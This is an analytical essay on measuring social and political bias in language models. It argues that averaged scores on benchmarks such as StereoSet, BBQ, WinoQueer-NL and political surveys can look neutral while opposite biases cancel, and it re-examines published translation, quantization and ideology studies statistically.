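StereoSet gives a model a context and three continuations: one that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it and one that is unrelated. CrowS-Pairs uses pairs of sentences that differ in a single substitution, such as the name of a social group. For both, the main score is the share of items on which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical version than to its opposite. Manduru and Domeniconi (2025) explain in *Beyond Bias Scores* that a share of one half counts as neutral, and any other share as a lean toward or against the stereotypes.

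Treating 50% as the neutral score is reasonable. Even a model with no stereotypes would find one sentence in each pair slightly more likely than the other, if only because it contains a more common word. Over many pairs, these chance differences should favour the stereotype about as often as its opposite, so a share well above 50% is evidence of a real bias. But a share of 50% is not evidence that the model has no biases, because a model that strongly prefers the stereotype on 50 pairs out of 100 and strongly prefers its opposite on the other 50 also scores 50%.

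StereoSet's combined score has the same weakness. It multiplies the share of items on which the model avoids the unrelated continuation by

$$1 - \frac{|0.5 - p|}{0.5},$$

where $p$ is the share of the remaining choices that fit the stereotype. The formula contains an absolute value, but it applies only after all the choices have gone into $p$, so it cannot stop them from cancelling.

BBQ asks questions about two people, such as which of them has trouble remembering things, and always offers "unknown" as a third answer. When the text does not settle the question, "unknown" is correct. For these ambiguous questions, the score multiplies the share of wrong answers by how far they lean towards the stereotype. If $N_s$ answers fit the stereotype, $N_a$ go against it and $N_u$ are "unknown", that works out as

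$$\frac{N_s + N_a}{N_u + N_s + N_a}\left(\frac{2N_s}{N_s + N_a} - 1\right) = \frac{N_s - N_a}{N_u + N_s + N_a}.$$

The BBQ score is the average of +1 for each stereotypical answer, −1 for each anti-stereotypical one and 0 for each "unknown".

### A score that is zero only without bias

Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*, propose a formal requirement that rules out cancellation. They wrote it for word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that related words lie close together. If "nurse" lies closer to female words than to male words, the embedding has a gender bias for that word. For a set of words $T$ that ought to be neutral, they require a bias score $b$ to satisfy

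$$b(T) = b_0 \iff s(t, A_i) = s(t, A_j) \text{ for every word } t \text{ in } T \text{ and all groups } A_i, A_j,$$

where $b_0$ is the value that stands for "no bias" and $s(t, A)$ is how closely word $t$ is associated with group $A$. In other words, the score may be neutral only if every single word is. *The SAME score* (2022) states the same condition. The justification in both is that individual biases can do harm even when they cancel on average.

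Schröder and colleagues show that two well-known bias scores fail. One is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares two sets of words, such as stereotypically male jobs and stereotypically female jobs. Suppose each set has two jobs, one with an association of +0.3 and the other −0.3, where positive means closer to male words. Both sets average zero, so WEAT's effect size is zero, although all four jobs have a gender bias. If all four associations were zero, the effect size would be undefined, because WEAT divides by their standard deviation, which would also be zero.

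The other score, Direct Bias, averages absolute values, so biases cannot cancel between words. It fails because it measures every word along one "gender direction", which the method estimates from word pairs such as "man" and "woman". In BERT, two unusual pairs out of 25 largely determined that direction. If the direction is wrong, a strongly biased word can score zero.

The requirement can be applied to scores for language models as well:

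| Score | Neutral value | When it is neutral despite bias |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs share | 50% | Opposite preferences on equal numbers of items |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | 0 | Equal numbers of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical answers |
| WEAT effect size | 0 | Both sets of words have the same average association |
| Direct Bias | 0 | The estimated direction misses the bias |
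| Average with negative values set to zero | 0 | Every preference is against the stereotype |
| Average absolute preference | 0 | Never |

Only the last one passes, and it requires the model's probabilities. A forced choice between two sentences is scored as +1 or −1, so its absolute value is always 1, however weak the preference. In practice, the measure is also never exactly zero, because any difference in wording makes one sentence slightly more likely. The requirement specifies what a score of zero should mean, but not how large a score must be to indicate a social bias.

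### A Dutch average of 50.53%

*WinoQueer-NL* (Beuk and Spanakis, 2026) adapts an English test of stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people for Dutch. Beuk and Spanakis surveyed 43 Dutch-speaking LGBTQ+ people about which translated stereotypes were familiar and which others were missing. The resulting test has 42,906 sentence pairs, in which one sentence applies a stereotype to an LGBTQ+ identity and the other applies it to straight or cisgender (not transgender) people. Thirteen models preferred the sentence about the LGBTQ+ identity in 50.53% of pairs on average, but the figure varied widely between identities.

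| Identity | Share of the test | Stereotypical sentence preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Non-binary | 4% | 79% |
| Transgender | 9% | 74% |
| Pansexual | 4% | 60% |
| Bisexual | 12% | 59% |
| Lesbian | 5% | 55% |
| Asexual | 7% | 51% |
| LGBTQ | 26% | 46% |
| Queer | 22% | 40% |
| Gay | 10% | 37% |

"LGBTQ" and "queer" make up nearly half of the test and score below 50%, while the two identities with the highest scores make up only 13%. Weighting each identity equally raises the average to 55.63%. When identities are weighted by their share of the test, the average is half a point from neutral, but the root mean square distance of their scores from neutral is 12 points. Single models also have biases in opposite directions. BERTje, a Dutch model, scored 52% overall, but 85% for transgender people and 21% for the label "LGBTQ". Llama-3.2-1B scored 96% for non-binary people and 6% for gay people.

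Beuk and Spanakis warn that strong opposite preferences can produce a score near 50, and they set no threshold for calling a model fair. They also point out that a low score may mean that a model is biased against straight people, or only that the Dutch words for "straight" and "cisgender" are rarer or less natural in these sentences. Their method compares the likelihood of only the words that the two sentences share, but that likelihood still depends on the identity term next to them.

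The high scores could have the same cause. "Transgender" and "non-binary" are the only two identities that the test always pairs with "cis" or "cisgender". If "cis" and "cisgender" were rare in the models' training data, the models may assign a low probability to any sentence containing them, which would raise both scores. The study cannot separate this effect from real stereotyping, and it reports no confidence intervals. The spread between identities is large, but it is unclear how much of it is social bias.

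### Setting negative scores to zero

Bhatnagar prevents cancellation by replacing every preference against a stereotype with zero before averaging. This rule ignores one direction of bias and also counts noise as bias. If a model's preferences are normally distributed across items with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average after this replacement is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\sigma$. A standard deviation of 2.5 would therefore produce a score of about 1.00 in a model with no average preference, and Bhatnagar calls scores from 1.00 to 1.49 "moderate bias". The paper prints seven individual scores from open models as samples. Three of them have absolute values close to 3, and two of those three are negative.

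Clipping can also change which language looks worse. Bhatnagar tested six open models in English and five Indian languages. On clipped averages, English (1.40) came out as slightly more biased than Marathi (1.39), Tamil (1.38) and Hinglish (1.30), which mixes Hindi and English. Yet the significance tests, which used the unclipped scores, found English less biased than all five of the others. Both results are possible if preferences in English are stronger in both directions. For example, scores of +3 and −3 have a clipped average of 1.5 and a plain average of 0, while two scores of +1 have a clipped and a plain average of 1. (The tests also compare ranks instead of averages, which may contribute.)

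A tester can keep the advantage of clipping without this drawback by reporting two averages, one with negative values set to zero and one with positive values set to zero and the minus sign dropped. The first minus the second is the signed average, and their sum is the average absolute preference.

### "Unknown" and random answers

Several kinds of behaviour can produce a BBQ score near zero, and some of them have little to do with fairness. The table gives the expected results on 90 ambiguous questions.

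| Behaviour | Stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical | "Unknown" | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "unknown" | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Answers at random | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Always picks the first option | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Strong biases in opposite directions | 45 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly "unknown", otherwise leans to the stereotype | 7 | 2 | 81 | +0.06 |

Manduru and Domeniconi use the term "vacuous neutrality" for low bias scores that result from guessing, indiscriminate abstention or sticking to one option. They tested nine models of 0.5 to 5 billion parameters, and all nine scored within about 15 points of zero on BBQ's bias scale, which runs from −100 to +100. The Qwen 2.5 models were consistently near zero, but their F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was only about 16% on ambiguous questions. If F1 is averaged over the three answer letters, a model that always chose the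 same letter would score about 17%. Qwen2.5-3B did concentrate its answers on a single position. Phi-3.5-Mini also had low bias scores, but its F1 on ambiguous questions was over 90%. Reporting accuracy alongside the bias score is enough to distinguish these two cases.

The last row of the table is harder to judge, because the model is usually right. When Vedula and colleagues replaced explicit labels with indirect cues, the average bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and the share of "unknown" answers fell from 87% to 27%. Dividing each bias score by the share of other answers gives a bias of about 0.38 with labels and 0.42 with cues among the answers that named someone. This calculation is rough, since it divides one average by another, but it suggests that the score rose mainly because the models abstained less often, and that the few answers they gave with explicit labels were already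 almost as stereotyped.

Fairness instructions and five worked examples in the prompt lowered the score with cues back to 0.06 and raised the share of "unknown" answers to 89%. The same calculation gives a lean of about 0.55, so the examples seem to have made the models abstain more often without making the remaining answers any fairer. A low score that depends on abstention is poor evidence about tasks in which the model has to choose, although BBQ is right to reward "unknown" when a question can't be answered.

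### Translating the test

In the first section, Kumar's finding that scores moved closer to neutral in translation had three possible explanations: less bias, cancellation or noise. The study goes a long way towards separating them. It covers ten open models of 7 to 11 billion parameters and 362 English items, of which 200 come from StereoSet, 125 from BBQ and 37 are new. Google Translate rendered them into seven other languages. For each item, Kumar computed

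$$\frac{e^{\ell_s}}{e^{\ell_s} + e^{\ell_a}},$$

where $\ell_s$ and $\ell_a$ are the average log-probabilities per token (a word or piece of a word) of the stereotypical and the opposite continuation. A score of 0.5 means that the model finds both equally likely. In English the average was 0.536. It was lower in every other language for every model, which makes 70 falls out of 70.

Scores also move when only the wording changes, so a fall should be compared with this noise floor. To measure it, Kumar translated the English items into German, Finnish or Japanese and back, and scored the results in English. The average typically moved by 0.008. Much of that movement comes from the limited number of items. If the score changes for $n$ items have a long-run mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, their average in one test will typically be about $\sigma\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$ away from zero,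 which is 0.008 for $n = 360$ and $\sigma = 0.20$.

| | Average score | Stereotype preferred | Fall beyond that from rewording | Correlation with English, item by item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.536 | 63% | | |
| Spanish | 0.528 | 57% | 0.006 | 0.31 |
| French | 0.519 | 57% | 0.016 | 0.32 |
| Chinese | 0.517 | 54% | 0.018 | 0.28 |
| Arabic | 0.516 | 56% | 0.018 | 0.18 |
| Korean | 0.510 | 54% | 0.025 | 0.13 |
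| Hindi | 0.506 | 54% | 0.029 | 0.20 |
| Swahili | 0.505 | 51% | 0.028 | 0.20 |

All ten models read the same translations, so the 70 falls are not independent evidence. Kumar therefore averaged over models first and then compared items. The falls in Hindi, Korean and Swahili were clearly larger than rewording could explain, those in French, Chinese and Arabic were borderline, and Spanish showed no detectable difference. Most of the fall came from StereoSet items. On the BBQ and new items alone, no language had a reliable fall, but there were too few of these items to rule one out.

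So in some languages the models preferred these stereotypes less on average, but their preferences on individual items stayed about as strong. The average distance of an item's score from 0.5 was 0.12 in English and between 0.11 and 0.16 in the other languages except Hindi. Hindi's was 0.08, but only because its longer continuations diluted the effect of a single word. The preferences shifted to different items, and an item's English score had a correlation of 0.48 with its score after rewording but only 0.23 with its score after translation. Of the items on which a model leaned towards the stereotype in English, translation reversed the lean in 23% and brought 32% close to neutral. Rewording reversed it in 15% and brought 16% close to neutral.

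In one item, an elderly woman tries to set up a smartphone, and the model can continue with her needing constant help, which is the stereotype, or managing alone. Aya-23 gave the stereotype a score of 0.83 in English, 0.88 in Chinese and 0.32 in Spanish. Qwen-2.5 gave it 0.93 in English, 0.72 in Spanish and 0.41 in Swahili. Increases and decreases like these partly cancel out when averaged over many items.

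Even the English average leaves out most of the preferences. It differs from neutral by 0.036, and the square of that difference is at most 9% of the preferences' mean squared distance from neutral. The rest is not all social bias, since a continuation can also be more likely because it uses more common words or reads more naturally. Kumar also cautions that distance from 0.5 does not measure harm.

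### What could still explain the translated scores

Weak correlations would also arise if models' scores were erratic in languages they handle less well. Kumar had another model reword the Hindi and Spanish items in the same language, and the scores barely changed, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.82. Scores from different models also matched about as closely on translated items as on English ones. So the item scores are not just noise, at least in Hindi and Spanish. But the rewordings stayed close to the original and kept the words that distinguish the stereotype from its opposite, which a translation has to change.

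Bad translation is another possible explanation. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged whether each translation preserved the contrast between the two continuations, and fully approved 69% of them. For those items alone, the fall beyond that caused by rewording was 0.018, compared with 0.020 for all items, and the correlation with English rose only to 0.27. A native speaker might still notice shifts in meaning that the model missed.

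Kumar could not rule out that all the models share a sensitivity to surface wording. Sentence length and word frequency explained only 5 to 12% of the changes, but there are other surface features. Kumar also could not determine whether the models' stereotypes differ between languages or whether translation changes what an item expresses. DIF in translated benchmarks presents the same difficulty. Kumar wrote 21 more items directly in the seven other languages, but a native speaker checked only the Hindi ones, and none has an English counterpart.

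The study also found that testers can produce a neutral average by accident if they mislabel which answers are stereotypes. In BBQ, which answer fits the stereotype depends on the group and on whether the question is negative, and the benchmark lists the answers in random order. Code that takes the first answer as the stereotype therefore gives each item a random sign. In a public release of StereoSet, the label 0 marks the anti-stereotype, which is easy to misread as the stereotype. When Kumar put both labelling errors back into the analysis, the English average dropped to 0.49 and none of the 70 comparisons showed a reliable fall.

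### Compressing the model

Kumar ran all ten models in compressed form but did not measure how compression affected their scores. The compression technique, quantization, stores each model parameter in fewer bits, such as 4 or 8 instead of 16, to save memory. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compressed ten models in five ways each and compared the answers of the 50 compressed versions with those of the originals. They used 13 bias datasets with about 85,000 questions. Nine of the datasets offer fixed answers, and four ask the model to write text.

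With a correction for the number of tests, 11.4% of the average bias scores changed significantly, about as often for the better as for the worse. Even among scores with no significant change, 13 to 14% of responses flipped on BBQ and on IAT, a word-association test, and 21% flipped between biased and unbiased on FMT10K, a set of multi-turn conversations.

The 21% is the least certain of these figures. Hua and colleagues used a second model, LLaMA Guard 3, to classify each written response as safe or unsafe, and had one graduate student check its labels on three other datasets, not on FMT10K. When the classifier's labels showed that compression had changed a response from safe to unsafe or back, the student agreed in 85 to 90% of cases on one dataset but in only 40 to 55% on the other two. Hua and colleagues therefore treat their rates on those two as upper bounds, but they are not strict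 upper bounds, because the student also found a change in 12% of the pairs that the classifier had marked as unchanged. Most pairs were marked as unchanged, so these missed changes could roughly offset the false alarms and leave the total about right, even though the classifier is often wrong about which responses changed. The figures for BBQ and IAT do not depend on a classifier, since those tests have fixed answers.

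### Flips of uncertain answers

Quantization slightly changes every parameter, which may be enough to switch a model's answer when it gives two options probabilities of 51% and 49%. Hua and colleagues measured uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 when a model puts all its probability on one option and 1 when it gives every option the same probability. On every dataset where uncertainty varied, uncertain answers flipped much more often than more certain ones.

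| Answers that changed | Entropy up to 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.66 | Above 0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 6% | 12% | 21% |
| BiasLens-Choices | 0% | 6% | 18% |
| StereoSet | 1% | 2% | 11% |

They also trained one small model to be less certain on BBQ questions before compressing it, and its answers then flipped more often. The training may have changed other things too, but the result supports the idea that uncertainty causes flips.

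This makes many of the flips less alarming. If rounding errors push close calls in random directions, the average stays the same because the model's tendencies have hardly changed, and a "flip" may be a move from 51% to 49%. The share of flipped answers also ignores direction, so random flips don't cancel out, and it needs a baseline, such as the share that flip when the tester rewords a question without changing the model. The study has none, but Kumar's results give a rough idea of how large it might be. Machine rewording changed which group a model preferred on 28% of English BBQ items, about twice the 13 to 14% that Hua and colleagues found for quantization. The two studies used different models and scoring methods, so the comparison is loose, but the quantization rate is not obviously higher than an irrelevant change would produce.

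However, random flips should not move whole groups, and Hua and colleagues report large shifts for some. On BBQ, the share of biased answers fell by 14.1 points for short people in one compressed version of Qwen 2.5 14B and rose by 18.6 points for men in one of Qwen 2.5 0.5B. These figures come from different models, although Hua and colleagues describe the range in their introduction as occurring "within the same model".

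Chance could explain the 14.1-point fall for short people much more easily than the other shift. If a share $f$ of $n$ answers flips, each equally likely to go either way, the net shift has a standard error of $\sqrt{f/n}$. BBQ has only 64 questions about short people, and about 26% of the answers flipped across the compressed versions of that model, so the standard error is about 6.4 points. A fall of at least 14.1 points would happen by chance roughly once in 70 tries. With 50 compressed models and many groups, a search for the largest shifts would probably find several that large.

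Biased answers about men rose by 18.6 points. There are 732 questions about men, and 39% of the answers flipped, so the standard error is 2.3 points and the rise is eight times as large. The true error is larger because BBQ builds many questions from the same templates, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. Biased answers about women also rose, by 17.0 points, in the same compressed model, so it became more biased about both and the two shifts do not offset each other.

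Better evidence of opposite shifts comes from combining all five compressed versions of Qwen 2.5 14B. Biased answers fell by 10.3 points for short people (95% interval 5.3 to 15.0) and rose by 11.0 points for Nigerians (6.0 to 16.5). However, Hua and colleagues list the groups with the most extreme shifts, and the largest of many noisy estimates tend to be exaggerated. The intervals do not account for this selection. Across all models, the shift for short people was only −1.1 points. A fairer test would pick the extreme groups using half the questions and measure their shifts on the other half. Real shifts would mostly persist, while shifts due to chance would shrink towards zero.

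## Political centrism in voters and language models

Political scientists often average a voter's opinions on many issues into a single left-right ideology score. A voter with a score near the middle may hold moderate opinions on most issues, or strong left-wing opinions on some and strong right-wing opinions on others. Researchers now score language models on the same scales, so the dispute over which kind of voter is more common is also relevant to whether a model with a moderate score gives moderate answers on individual issues.

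### Voters who look moderate

In a 2016 study, the political scientist David Broockman argued that ideology scores measure how consistently people take one side, not how moderate their opinions are. His example is an uncle who wants the United States to nationalise health care and to jail gay people. On a scale from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right), the uncle is at −3 on health care and +3 on gay rights, so he averages zero. His representative in Congress is at +1 on both issues and averages +1. The uncle therefore counts as the more moderate of the two, even though his opinions are on average 3 points from the middle and the representative's are only 1 point from it.

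Broockman surveyed members of the public and state legislators on a dozen issues, with seven possible answers to each. The public looked more moderate than the legislators when he averaged each person's answers, but more extreme when he averaged the answers' distances from the middle. For instance, about 40% of Americans seemed to be left of most Democratic officials on taxes.

Distance from the middle ignores direction, so careless answers inflate it. Someone who chose among the seven options at random would be 1.7 points from the middle on average, compared with 1 point for a legislator who took a party's usual position (−1 or +1) on every issue. This may matter because Broockman also found that people less engaged in politics were slightly more likely to support extreme policies.

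Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Moderates*, tried to separate real centrists from people with an idiosyncratic mix of opinions and from people who answer carelessly. They used surveys of more than 280,000 Americans, with at least 20 policy questions each, and reduced every question to two possible answers. Their method uses the pattern of each person's answers. Suppose that, among people whose opinions follow the left-right scale, anyone who gives the conservative answer to question 1 also gives it to questions 2 and 3, and anyone who gives it to question 2 also gives it to question 3. A centrist might then answer liberal, liberal, conservative. Someone who answers conservative, liberal, liberal has a mix of opinions that does not fit the scale.

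Real answers are less tidy, so Fowler and colleagues worked with probabilities. The chance that person $i$ says yes to question $j$ is

$$P(\text{yes}) = \begin{cases} \Lambda(\beta_j(x_i - \alpha_j)) & \text{if the person's opinions follow the scale,} \\ \lambda_j & \text{if they are idiosyncratic,} \\ 1/2 & \text{if the person answers carelessly.} \end{cases}$$

The first line is the item response curve from educational testing, with a person's ideology $x_i$ in place of ability. The method assigns each person to the line that best predicts their answers. It assigned 73% of people to the first line, many of them near the middle of the scale. Fowler and colleagues concluded that those near the middle are genuine centrists and outnumber both the idiosyncratic and the careless.

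Broockman and Lauderdale's (2025) reply, also titled *Moderates*, showed that the three lines are not equally flexible. The first allows every person a different $x_i$, but $\lambda_j$ is the same for everyone in the second group. The second group can therefore fit libertarians, who are conservative on economics and liberal on social issues, but not also people with the reverse opinions. The method usually puts the people who don't fit in the first group, near the middle of the scale. Geometrically, the first group is a line and the second is a point, so more people will be close to the first whatever their politics.

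To find out how much this matters, Broockman and Lauderdale simulated voters whose opinions they knew. In one simulation, 5,000 voters had unrelated opinions in 15 policy areas, so no left-right scale could summarise them. The method still classified three-quarters of them as left-right thinkers. In another, a single process generated all the voters and reproduced the correlations between answers in the real surveys. The method found about the same share of left-right thinkers as in the real data. The 73% is therefore weak evidence about how many voters are centrists. But a flawed method can still give a roughly correct estimate, so it doesn't follow that most of them resemble the uncle.

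### What yes-or-no answers can reveal

A yes-or-no question separates people on either side of a cutoff, so a single answer can't show that someone is moderate. The next table compares the uncle with a centrist who is at 0 on both issues.

| Question | Centrist's answer | Uncle's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Health care, cutoff at +1 | Liberal | Liberal |
| Gay rights, cutoff at −1 | Conservative | Conservative |
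| Health care, cutoff at −1 | Conservative | Liberal |
| Gay rights, cutoff at +1 | Liberal | Conservative |

A survey that asked only the first two questions could not tell these people apart. It would need two questions about the same issue with different cutoffs. Without them, an analyst has to infer a person's position on one issue from their answers on others. That is safe only if the left-right scale explains most opinions, which is the claim in dispute.

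One of the surveys that Fowler and colleagues used, from 2010, asked both whether to abolish the minimum wage and whether to raise it to $15 an hour. The people the method classified as centrists were the most likely to reject both, as real centrists should. This is better evidence than the 73% figure, but it covers only one issue, and the two proposals are so far apart that people who reject both can hold a wide range of opinions.

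Fowler and colleagues also found that their centrists took extreme positions less often than liberals or conservatives did. They counted a position as extreme if fewer than 35% of respondents chose it, but a popular position can still be far from what either party proposes. By this rule, the tax opinions that put 40% of Americans to the left of most Democratic officials would not count as extreme. The careless respondents took extreme positions most often, which Fowler and colleagues offer as a possible explanation for Broockman's results. However, they classified only 10 of the 770 people who answered both minimum-wage questions as careless, so carelessness would have to be much more common in Broockman's survey to explain much of what he found.

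Broockman and Lauderdale recommend offering several options on each issue and asking the same people again later. Repetition separates stable opinions from noise, as it did for the gender gaps of large employers. They cite an analysis of repeated surveys in which the left-right scale explained only about a quarter of the stable variation in opinion. They also report that only 18% of people in the 2016 study supported a policy between the two parties' positions on the typical issue, and that people with mixed opinions were no more likely to do so than consistent liberals or conservatives. These findings favour the view that many apparent moderates have real opinions on both sides, though it is less clear how many of those opinions are as strong as the uncle's.

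### Forty-three models among voters and politicians

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues placed 43 language models on scales that political scientists use for people. They told the models to act as members of Congress voting on 1,221 bills, as Supreme Court justices deciding 1,749 cases, and as voters answering 46 policy questions from a 2022 survey of 60,000 Americans.

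The models' political position depended on the group they were compared with. Compared with legislators, they were spread across most of the gap between the two parties on the main left-right axis. Compared with justices, they were all to the left of the moderate conservatives John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, but most agreed with Democratic and Republican appointees about equally often. Compared with voters, every model was on the Democratic side, and the most conservative ones were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

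Aldahoul and colleagues argue that the models, like many moderate voters, have a moderate overall position that is "the net result of offsetting strongly partisan expressed positions" on particular topics. Their figures from the voter survey do not support this as a general description. Across all models and issues, about half of the positions were to the left of the average strong Democrat and only about 3% were to the right of the average strong Republican, so the biases mostly add up rather than cancel out. GPT-4o, for example, was level with strong Democrats or to their left on all eight issues in the 2022 survey.

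The description fits some models. In the next table, a score of 0 represents the average strong Democrat and a score of 1 the average strong Republican.

| Issue (2022 survey) | Median voter | Claude 4.5 Haiku | Phi 3.5 MoE | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 0.39 | 0.49 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Gun control | 0.33 | 0.43 | 1.13 | 0.06 |
| Immigration | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.00 | −0.46 |
| Abortion | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.34 |
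| Climate | 0.14 | 0.13 | −0.65 | −0.26 |
| Policing | 0.43 | 0.19 | 1.45 | 0.84 |
| Government spending | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.02 | −0.05 |
| Executive orders | 0.17 | 0.11 | −0.15 | 0.11 |
| Plain average | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.28 | −0.04 |
| Root mean square distance from the median voter | | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku and Phi 3.5 MoE have almost the same average as the median voter. But Phi is to the right of strong Republicans on guns and policing and to the left of strong Democrats on climate and health care, and its typical distance from the median voter is about three times Haiku's. Aldahoul and colleagues highlight Mistral Large's one fairly conservative position, on policing, but its other positions are so liberal that its average is still far from the centre.

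Each issue has only four to eight questions, so a few changed answers can greatly shift a model's score on that issue. The 2024 edition of the survey provides a rough check. Phi was again far to the right on guns and policing, at 1.63, and to the left of strong Democrats on climate, at −0.28, so its opposite leanings do not appear to be specific to one questionnaire. Haiku's positions were less even than before, ranging from 0.83 on taxes to −1.05 on cultural issues.

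People rarely ask a chatbot to fill in a survey, so Aldahoul and colleagues also took 1,019 real political conversations between users and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and put the users' questions to five newer models. Three AI judges labelled each reply liberal, neutral or conservative. All three gave a valid label on 883 questions, and the study used the majority label.

| Model | Liberal | Conservative | Liberal minus conservative (points) | Either |
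|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (original replies) | 12.8% | 6.5% | +6.3 | 19% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20.4% | 13.4% | +7.1 | 34% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 29.6% | 6.0% | +23.5 | 36% |

Grok's net lean was nearly as balanced as that of the original replies, but it took a side almost as often as Mistral Large 3. It leaned conservative on war and surveillance and liberal on criminal justice and economics. However, about a third of its conservative replies answered requests for alternate histories involving Nazi Germany, and such stories are a questionable measure of a model's politics. The judges also agreed only moderately with one another, so some of Grok's apparent partisanship may be due to judging errors.

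These leanings may have little effect on users in ordinary conversation. In an experiment with 1,523 Americans, Aldahoul and colleagues chose models with liberal or conservative positions on an issue and had participants discuss the issue with them for three minutes. Models that behaved naturally had no detectable influence. Instructing the models to argue for one side raised the effect by about 11 percentage points. No measure of a model's default opinions, including an average in which opposite biases cancel out, would detect that kind of steering.

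### A variance that repeats the mean

To show that models and voters hold inconsistent opinions, Aldahoul and colleagues coded each conservative answer in the voter survey as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then calculated the variance of each respondent's answers. With this coding, a high variance cannot be a sign of offsetting partisan opinions, although they treat it as one.

The identity from the first section says that the mean square equals the squared mean plus the variance. The square of +1 and the square of −1 are both 1, so the mean square is always 1. If $m$ is the mean answer, then

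$$\text{variance} = 1 - m^2.$$

The variance follows from the mean, so it adds no information. Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, gave 8 conservative and 38 liberal answers, so its mean is −30/46, or −0.65. The formula then gives a variance of 0.57, which matches the published figure. Ranking respondents by variance therefore only ranks them by how close their mean is to zero. In the earlier table, the centrist and the uncle each give two liberal and two conservative answers, so both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the highest possible.

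Converting the published variances back into shares of answers makes them easier to read:

| | Variance | Implied split of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, average | 0.60 | 82 to 18 |
| Strong partisans, average | 0.61 | 81 to 19 |
| Median voter | 0.79 | 73 to 27 |

So the finding that models are about as consistent as strong partisans means only that both give one side's answer about four times in five. Aldahoul and colleagues use a similar variance to measure how often models side with each party on bills and court cases, and describe the models as about evenly split. The median variance for court cases is 0.99, which is close to even (a 55 to 45 split), but for bills it is 0.66, a 79 to 21 split.

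The same problem affects Aldahoul and colleagues' comparison of models before and after the training that turns a base model, which simply predicts text, into a chat assistant. In all three model families they analysed, this training moved the answers to the left and lowered their variance. They interpret the lower variance as a sign that training also made the models' opinions more coherent, but if a model starts near the centre and moves left, its variance has to fall whether or not its opinions become more coherent.

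They also report a second measure, based on how precisely an item response model can estimate each respondent's ideology. It does not solve the problem, because that precision depends mainly on where the respondent is on the scale. The positions on separate issues are much better evidence, since they show which answers go together. An analyst could also apply the split-half method from the hiring experiment to each issue's questions, which would help distinguish someone like the uncle from someone who answers at random.

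### Answers that ignore the question

A model can also get a neutral political score without having any political opinions. Aldahoul and colleagues tested their base models with the answer options in both orders. For every policy, the base version of Mistral Nemo chose whichever of "support" and "oppose" came first, so its average over the two orders is perfectly neutral on every question. Aldahoul and colleagues noticed this because they compared the two orders before averaging, and they excluded the model. The base models they kept gave the same answer in both orders more than 85% of the time.

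If a model agrees with every proposal regardless of the order of the answer options, reversing the options would not reveal this. Its score depends on the mix of proposals, so it would get a neutral score on a questionnaire with equal numbers of liberal and conservative ones. A model that rejects every proposal would get the same score.

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found two models close to that last case. He gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 Swiss federal referendums held between 2021 and 2026 and told them to vote. One refused almost every time, which left eight. Of the proposals, 23 were progressive and 17 were conservative. A No vote is a right-side answer on a progressive proposal and a left-side answer on a conservative one.

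| Voter | No to progressive proposals | No to conservative proposals | Left-side answers | Right-side answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 21 of 23 | 16 of 17 | 18 | 22 |
| Mistral Large | 18 of 23 | 15 of 17 | 20 | 20 |
| Always votes No | 23 of 23 | 17 of 17 | 17 | 23 |

Grok and Mistral rejected almost every proposal, which makes Grok look nearly balanced and Mistral perfectly balanced. Comparing the rates of Yes votes on progressive and conservative proposals separates political lean from this tendency to reject. Grok voted Yes on 9% of the progressive proposals and 6% of the conservative ones, a lean of 3 points to the left, even though it gave more right-side answers overall. By the same measure, Mistral leaned 10 points to the left. Neither difference is statistically significant, so the votes are poor evidence of a lean in either direction.

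Barmettler calls this pattern change-aversion. That is plausible for Grok, which rarely voted Yes in any of Switzerland's four national languages, but doubtful for Mistral, whose share of Yes votes rose from 17% in German to 82% in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. Mistral refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions, but even if every refusal counted as a No, its Yes share would be about 48%. A real preference for the status quo should not depend so much on the language of the ballot. Rewording the questions so that Yes means keeping the current law would show whether a model favors the status quo or just tends to say No.

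The same eight models also answered 67 questions from Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates. On those questions they generally agreed most with left-wing parties, but on the referendums most of them were closest to parties of the centre and centre-right. Barmettler suggests that the models favour progressive principles but reject concrete proposals that involve trade-offs, and that left-wing parties propose change more often. This explanation fits Grok and Mistral better than the other six models, which voted Yes on 45 to 65% of the proposals.

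Memorization is another possible explanation. GPT-5.4's votes matched the actual result in 47 of the 48 referendums, and most of these results were probably in its training data. Barmettler argues that having memorized the results would not determine which party a model agrees with, but if centrist parties were usually on the winning side, a model that reproduced the results would look centrist. He found no significant drop in accuracy on referendums held after a model's release. This comparison is weak, though, because two of the models he reports on had only eight such votes each, and both were somewhat less accurate on them.

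### Stances on 212 issues

In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) measured each issue separately instead of using a single political score. They took 212 political issues and 3,916 kinds of writing request, such as "write a blog about", from real conversations with chatbots, and combined the issues with the requests. In November 2024, they tested eight models on 1,000 of these requests for each issue, with five replies to each. One of the eight, Llama 3.1 70B, then rated every reply, including its own, on a five-point scale from entirely in favour to entirely against.

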